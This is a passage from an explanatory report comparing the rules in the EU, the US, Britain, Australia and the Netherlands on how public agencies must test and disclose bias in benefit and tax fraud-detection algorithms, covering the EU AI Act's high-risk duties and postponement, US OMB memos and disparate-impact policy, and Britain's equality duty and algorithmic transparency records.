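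But ignored internal warnings can also disappear from the record. The Australian lawyers' advice and Palmen's memo became public only because each scheme caused a scandal large enough to prompt an inquiry. Nobody knows how many similar memos agencies still have in their files, so the record could be biased in either direction.

Agencies could make internal controls easier to judge by recording which models they tested, what they found and which they dropped. DWP could do this now. According to the National Audit Office, the department has been developing three more models since 2022–23, to find undeclared self-employed earnings, savings and live-in partners, and a fourth to detect and correct fraud and error in Universal Credit claims. Internal analyses of pilot tools, obtained by Big Brother Watch, showed disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. Couling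 told MPs that DWP would probably deploy the models it had developed and see whether they were worth expanding.

If DWP abandons one of them because of these disparities, publishing the reason would be evidence that its controls work. If it deploys them all, the public should be able to see what it did about the disparities beforehand. An audit office could thoroughly test a random sample of government models each year, whether or not anyone had complained. That would give the first unbiased estimate of how many serious flaws insiders and outsiders both miss.

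## What the law requires agencies to test and disclose

Amsterdam chose to test Smart Check for bias, and DWP chose to mix randomly selected requests into its reviewers' caseload. No law specified which tests either had to run. As of December 2026, the EU has the most detailed rules for testing government fraud models, but they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. US federal agencies follow White House instructions that a later administration can withdraw. British departments have a broad legal duty to consider equality, but their transparency standard isn't law.

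### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's main testing duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

The European Commission treats software that flags benefit applications for signs of fraud as high-risk, even if a caseworker then decides the case, because a flag can lead to further checks, delay, suspension or refusal. An agency might argue that a fraud model isn't on the list because it only selects claims for a check. The Commission does not treat software that only picks which office handles an application as high-risk. It set out this reading of the law in May in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), but only the courts can give a binding one.

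The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include tax audits. *Recital 59*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, states that AI used in administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement AI. The line between administrative proceedings and law enforcement is hard to draw because a routine tax audit can turn up evidence for a prosecution. Tax credits are also hard to classify. The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit, so a new model for checking that benefit would probably be high-risk, while its model for checking income tax returns would not.

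The Act also applies only to software that infers how to produce its results from the data it receives. A formula written entirely by people probably doesn't qualify. The Act therefore wouldn't cover Robodebt's averaging, and it probably wouldn't cover the scoring rule for Dutch student grants.

### What EU agencies will have to do

The Act divides obligations between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds and uses its own model is both. Article 27 requires public bodies that deploy high-risk systems to assess how those systems affect fundamental rights.

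| | Provider's testing | Public body's rights assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Bias in the data, accuracy, security | Who is affected, possible harms, human oversight, complaints |
| When | Before launch, with monitoring afterwards | Before first use, with updates if the facts change |
| Who sees it | Regulators, on request | The regulator, and the public in summary |
| On failure | The regulator can order changes or withdrawal | The regulator can order the agency to comply |

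Each country decides whether its regulator can also fine public bodies.

For benefit systems, providers certify their own compliance, so no outsider has to approve a model before launch. An agency could also complete the rights assessment by writing that its model "may affect migrants" and describing its complaints process, without calculating any error rates.

The Act's duty to suspend is stronger. An agency that has reason to think a model puts people's rights at risk must stop using it and tell the provider and the regulator. But an agency that doesn't look for wrongful flags may never have such a reason. The Act requires monitoring after launch but doesn't mention random control samples, so an agency could monitor only the cases its model flags.

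### The postponement to 2027 and 2030

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems, because technical standards, guidance and national regulators were not ready. Systems already in use have longer:

| Public authority's system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| In use before 2 December 2027, design not significantly changed | By 2 August 2030 |
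| In use before 2 December 2027, design significantly changed later | From the change |
| First used on or after 2 December 2027 | From first use |

An agency that launches a model on 1 December 2027 gets up to 32 more months to comply than one that launches a day later. That rewards agencies for launching early and then not changing the design. The Act doesn't specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in design. If it does, an agency might put off retraining a biased model to avoid the new duties.

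Since July 2026, a change to the AI Act has allowed agencies that use AI to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if they strictly need it to find and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The regulation states that this permission creates no duty to test, so an agency can still choose not to measure ethnic disparities. But it can no longer say that the AI Act gives it no legal basis for measuring them.

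The ban on sharing could also hinder outside auditors, who might have to rely on totals. If national law allows it, an agency that wants an independent check could ask its national statistics office to link the records, as the Dutch student grant agency did.

Even before the high-risk duties start, EU agencies have to follow data protection and equality law. The GDPR requires an agency to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The agency doesn't have to publish the assessment.

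### America's rules for high-impact AI

The White House budget office, OMB, issued its current rules on federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025, in memo M-25-21. AI counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. An agency using high-impact AI must test it before launch, assess its effects before and during use, train staff to oversee it and offer people a remedy or appeal. The agency must also stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements.

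Agencies had a year to comply, until April 2026. They can waive requirements for a particular system, but JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that they must disclose the waivers publicly. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually. They don't have to publish the test results or the impact assessments.

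The definition is more open to dispute than the European one. The IRS could argue that a model that selects tax returns isn't a principal basis for denying a credit, because the decision comes later and depends on the taxpayer's documents. But when selection freezes a refund for months, it has a material effect before anyone looks at the evidence.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) describes the 2025 memo and its 2024 predecessor as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into working procedures. The 2025 memo kept most of those procedures despite the change of president. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the IAPP in *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* that the new memo refined existing practice and gave agencies no reason to start again.

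The 2025 memo is less specific about bias than the 2024 memo, which told agencies to check whether AI that affected people's rights performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and to reduce such disparities. The 2025 memo asks for safeguards to "mitigate any unlawful discrimination", as quoted in Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. An agency could read this as requiring it to compare groups only where the law already forbids the disparity.

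The memo also doesn't bind state governments. Michigan could launch another MiDAS without meeting any of its requirements.

### The retreat from disparate-impact rules

The word "unlawful" matters more now that the government has narrowed what it treats as discrimination. Under a disparate-impact rule, a practice can be illegal if it harms one group much more than others without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended the harm. For example, a state agency might flag every benefit claim from an address with more than six residents. If this flags mostly immigrant families and finds little fraud, it could violate a disparate-impact rule without mentioning anyone's origin.

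President Trump's Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, told federal agencies to give disparate-impact rules the lowest priority in enforcement. It also told the attorney general to start repealing those under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which apply to organisations that receive federal funding. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (DOJ) removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules. Those rules cover only recipients of DOJ money, but the department also coordinates Title VI enforcement across the government.

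The legal change affects the IRS less than state benefit agencies. Title VI covers organisations that receive federal funds, including state benefit agencies, but not federal agencies themselves. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection generally forbids only intentional discrimination, so a racial gap in tax audits that arises from the choice of what a model predicts was already hard to challenge in court. Private individuals have been unable to sue under Title VI's disparate-impact rules since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001, so enforcement depended on the federal government.

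The order removes much of the legal pressure on agencies to measure disparities, but it doesn't forbid them to do so. An official might worry that publishing a disparity would attract criticism from the White House. Group comparisons are useful even under the administration's own view of discrimination, because they can reveal that officials are deliberately treating two groups differently, which remains illegal.

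### The National Fraud Detection Center

The DOJ launched the National Fraud Detection Center in August 2026 to find people who defraud several federal programmes. According to SBA OIG's *Department of Justice Announces Launch of National Fraud Detection Center* (2026), prosecutors lead the centre, which pools analysts and technology to generate criminal leads. Its members include the FBI, the IRS's criminal investigators and about a dozen inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. Several state officials and South Carolina's social services department also take part.

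The official case for the centre is that an agency that sees only its own records can't spot someone who cheats several programmes at once. A person might report no income to a food assistance programme and a large payroll to a business loan programme. Weidinger (2026), in *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, wants permanent links between programmes' data, including for the temporary programmes that Congress creates in recessions. He notes that a federal pandemic unemployment programme had an improper payment rate of 36%. Not all of those payments were fraudulent, but the rate is still a strong reason to prepare before the next emergency.

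Linking more databases can also produce more false matches. Suppose each of five comparisons wrongly flags 1% of honest people, and the errors are unrelated. About 4.9% of honest people would be flagged at least once. If investigators pursued only people flagged at least twice, the share would fall to about 0.1%. The announcement doesn't mention how the centre will count wrong leads or compare them between groups.

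Before an agency cuts a federal benefit because of a computer match, a 1988 law normally requires it to verify the information independently, tell the recipient and allow time to respond. But Congress exempted matches by inspectors general from the matching rules in 2016, and inspectors general supply much of the centre's expertise.

Their role also complicates oversight. TIGTA, which criticised the IRS for setting no goal to reduce the racial gap in tax audits, is a member of the centre. SSA OIG (2026), Social Security's watchdog, signed the centre's charter and committed analysts to it. These offices would normally be the first to investigate if shared data led to false accusations. GAO is better placed to investigate because it answers to Congress.

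Anti-fraud specialists at the Program Integrity Alliance welcome the centre on the group's *Insights* page but argue that the government needs to stop fraudulent payments before they go out. They also argue that a sweep of hospices by the vice president's fraud task force exposed a long-standing problem with false positives.

### Britain's equality duty

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. The duty continues for as long as a body uses a system. It doesn't prescribe a test or a maximum disparity, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) doesn't have to publish its analysis.

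Britain's public sector equality duty can require an agency to investigate whether its software is biased. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by using facial recognition without trying to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data secret, but the judges held that this didn't excuse the police. By the same reasoning, a court can declare a benefits agency's conduct unlawful if the agency simply assumes that its fraud model is fair.

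Trendall reports that Amnesty International, discussing the advances model, told MPs that DWP may have created systems "untestable for discrimination" and then used that limitation as an excuse. The argument is strong on sex and disability, where DWP has published no usable comparison. But DWP has more evidence on race than it acknowledges. The Equality Act defines race to include nationality, so the model's higher referral rate for non-UK nationals is directly relevant to the duty.

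Britain also kept its law on indirect discrimination, which resembles the American disparate-impact rules. A claimant can challenge a practice that puts people of her age or race at a particular disadvantage, and DWP must then show that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. DWP would need evidence that the model works, so the missing precision figure is important.

### Seventeen empty fields

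Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe their algorithms. The government made it mandatory for departments in 2024 through policy, not legislation. The Department for Work and Pensions published its record for the advances model in December 2025, more than four years after it started using the model.

DWP left 17 fields of the record blank under an exemption meant to protect the prevention and detection of crime. They include the model's name and version number, how many requests it scores, what data DWP trained it on, how much data there was and how well it represented claimants. A fraudster might learn something from the data sources, but seems much less likely to benefit from the model's name or an overall statement of how well the training data represented older people.

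The transparency standard takes its exemption from freedom of information law, but not the safeguards that go with it. Under that law, Jake Hurfurt could challenge DWP's redactions before the information commissioner and a tribunal. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the transparency standard has no such route, so departments risk "marking their own homework". A reader can make a separate freedom of information request for the missing fields, but Hurfurt's request took almost four years to reach a ruling.

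In the parts it did fill in, DWP says it will retrain the model if performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities. When reviewers approve a flagged request, the median payment arrives one day later than for a request approved automatically. This suggests that a typical wrongful flag causes little delay if the reviewer corrects it, although the median doesn't rule out long delays for a few people. Claimants can appeal against payment decisions in the usual way, but DWP has no separate process for challenging the model.

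### Britain's two laws of 2025

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Agencies previously needed consent, a contract or specific legal authority to make such a decision if it significantly affected someone. Since February 2026 they have had more freedom to do so, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

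These safeguards may not help people the advances model flags, because an official reviews each case. They would apply if the review became a formality, and under the Act the extent of profiling is relevant to deciding whether it has.

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, which became law in December 2025, lets DWP require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs of ineligibility, such as savings above the £16,000 limit for Universal Credit. It also lets DWP take some debts directly from bank accounts. A match doesn't prove an overpayment, because a claimant might hold £20,000 in compensation that the benefit rules ignore.

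An independent reviewer must report on how DWP uses the bank checks, which is more oversight than the advances model had when it launched. But a review of whether the power is lawful and effective does not have to compare wrong matches across groups. DWP could make that comparison by recording the outcome of every match and checking a random sample of accounts that the banks did not report.

### Australia and the Netherlands

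Robodebt has led to less new law than its scale might suggest. The Australian government supported the Royal Commission's proposal for a legal framework for automated decisions and began consulting on one in late 2024, but does not appear to have passed one. From 10 December 2026, a separate privacy reform will require agencies to state in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help make, and the kinds of personal data those programs use.

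That rule covers simple formulas as well as AI, so it would have applied to Robodebt. But disclosing that software uses income data to calculate debts would not have revealed the averaging. A new tribunal, which replaced the old one in October 2024, may help more. Its appeals panel for cases that raise systemic issues could give a ruling like Terry Carney's wider influence.

The Dutch government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022 and asked ministries to enter, by the end of 2025, their high-risk AI and other algorithms that greatly affect people. No general law requires registration. The register's main advantage is that it includes fixed rules, such as the one for student grants. Outsiders can learn from it that a system exists and what it is for, but a complete entry need not show whom the system wrongly flags.

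### Four tests of the rules

| | Group tests before use | Random controls in service | Independent access | Power to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from December 2027 | Provider must look for bias | Not required | Regulators; equality bodies through them | Agency and regulator |
| US federal agencies | Testing required, group comparison not specified | Not required | GAO and inspectors general | Agency, which can also grant waivers |
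| Britain | Implied by the equality duty | Not required, though DWP uses them | National Audit Office, information commissioner | Courts; commissioner on data protection grounds |
| Australia | Not specified | Not required | Ombudsman, audit office | Courts |
| Netherlands, now | Implied by equality and data protection law | Not required | Court of Audit, data protection authority | Courts; data protection authority |

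The gap in the second column matters most. Tests before launch can miss problems that appear only with real applicants, as Amsterdam's tests did. Without random checks, even a regulator with full access can't tell what a model misses.

Governments object that more duties would slow fraud control. EU lawmakers worried about this even as they wrote the AI Act's high-risk list, and in *Recital 58* they warned against hampering innovation in public administration. DWP told Trendall that its technology is helping to cut fraud. Some fraud also gets through during each week of testing.

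The cost of delaying a model for testing depends on the model. The advances model directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years, so delaying it for three months to compare groups would have cost less than £420,000 in direct savings, plus any deterrent effect. Delay would cost far more in a pandemic, when criminals are using stolen identities to claim billions. An agency can collect a random control sample while the model is running, so that test causes no delay.

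Critics want stronger duties partly because voluntary disclosure has been slow. Selman argues that departments should work out what they can publish while they develop a tool, not after two years of outside pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that risk assessments, public inventories and ways to seek redress greatly increase trust in government AI. But more paperwork alone would not have exposed Robodebt, and a small council could spend its whole budget on assessments that nobody reads.

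Lawmakers could meet both concerns by basing the testing and disclosure duties on what a flag can do. After a quick test on past cases, an agency could start using a model that only prompts an official to open a file. For a model that freezes payments, the law could require the agency to publish a comparison across groups first. In an emergency, the agency could launch the model immediately but would have to switch it off after six months unless it had published the comparison.
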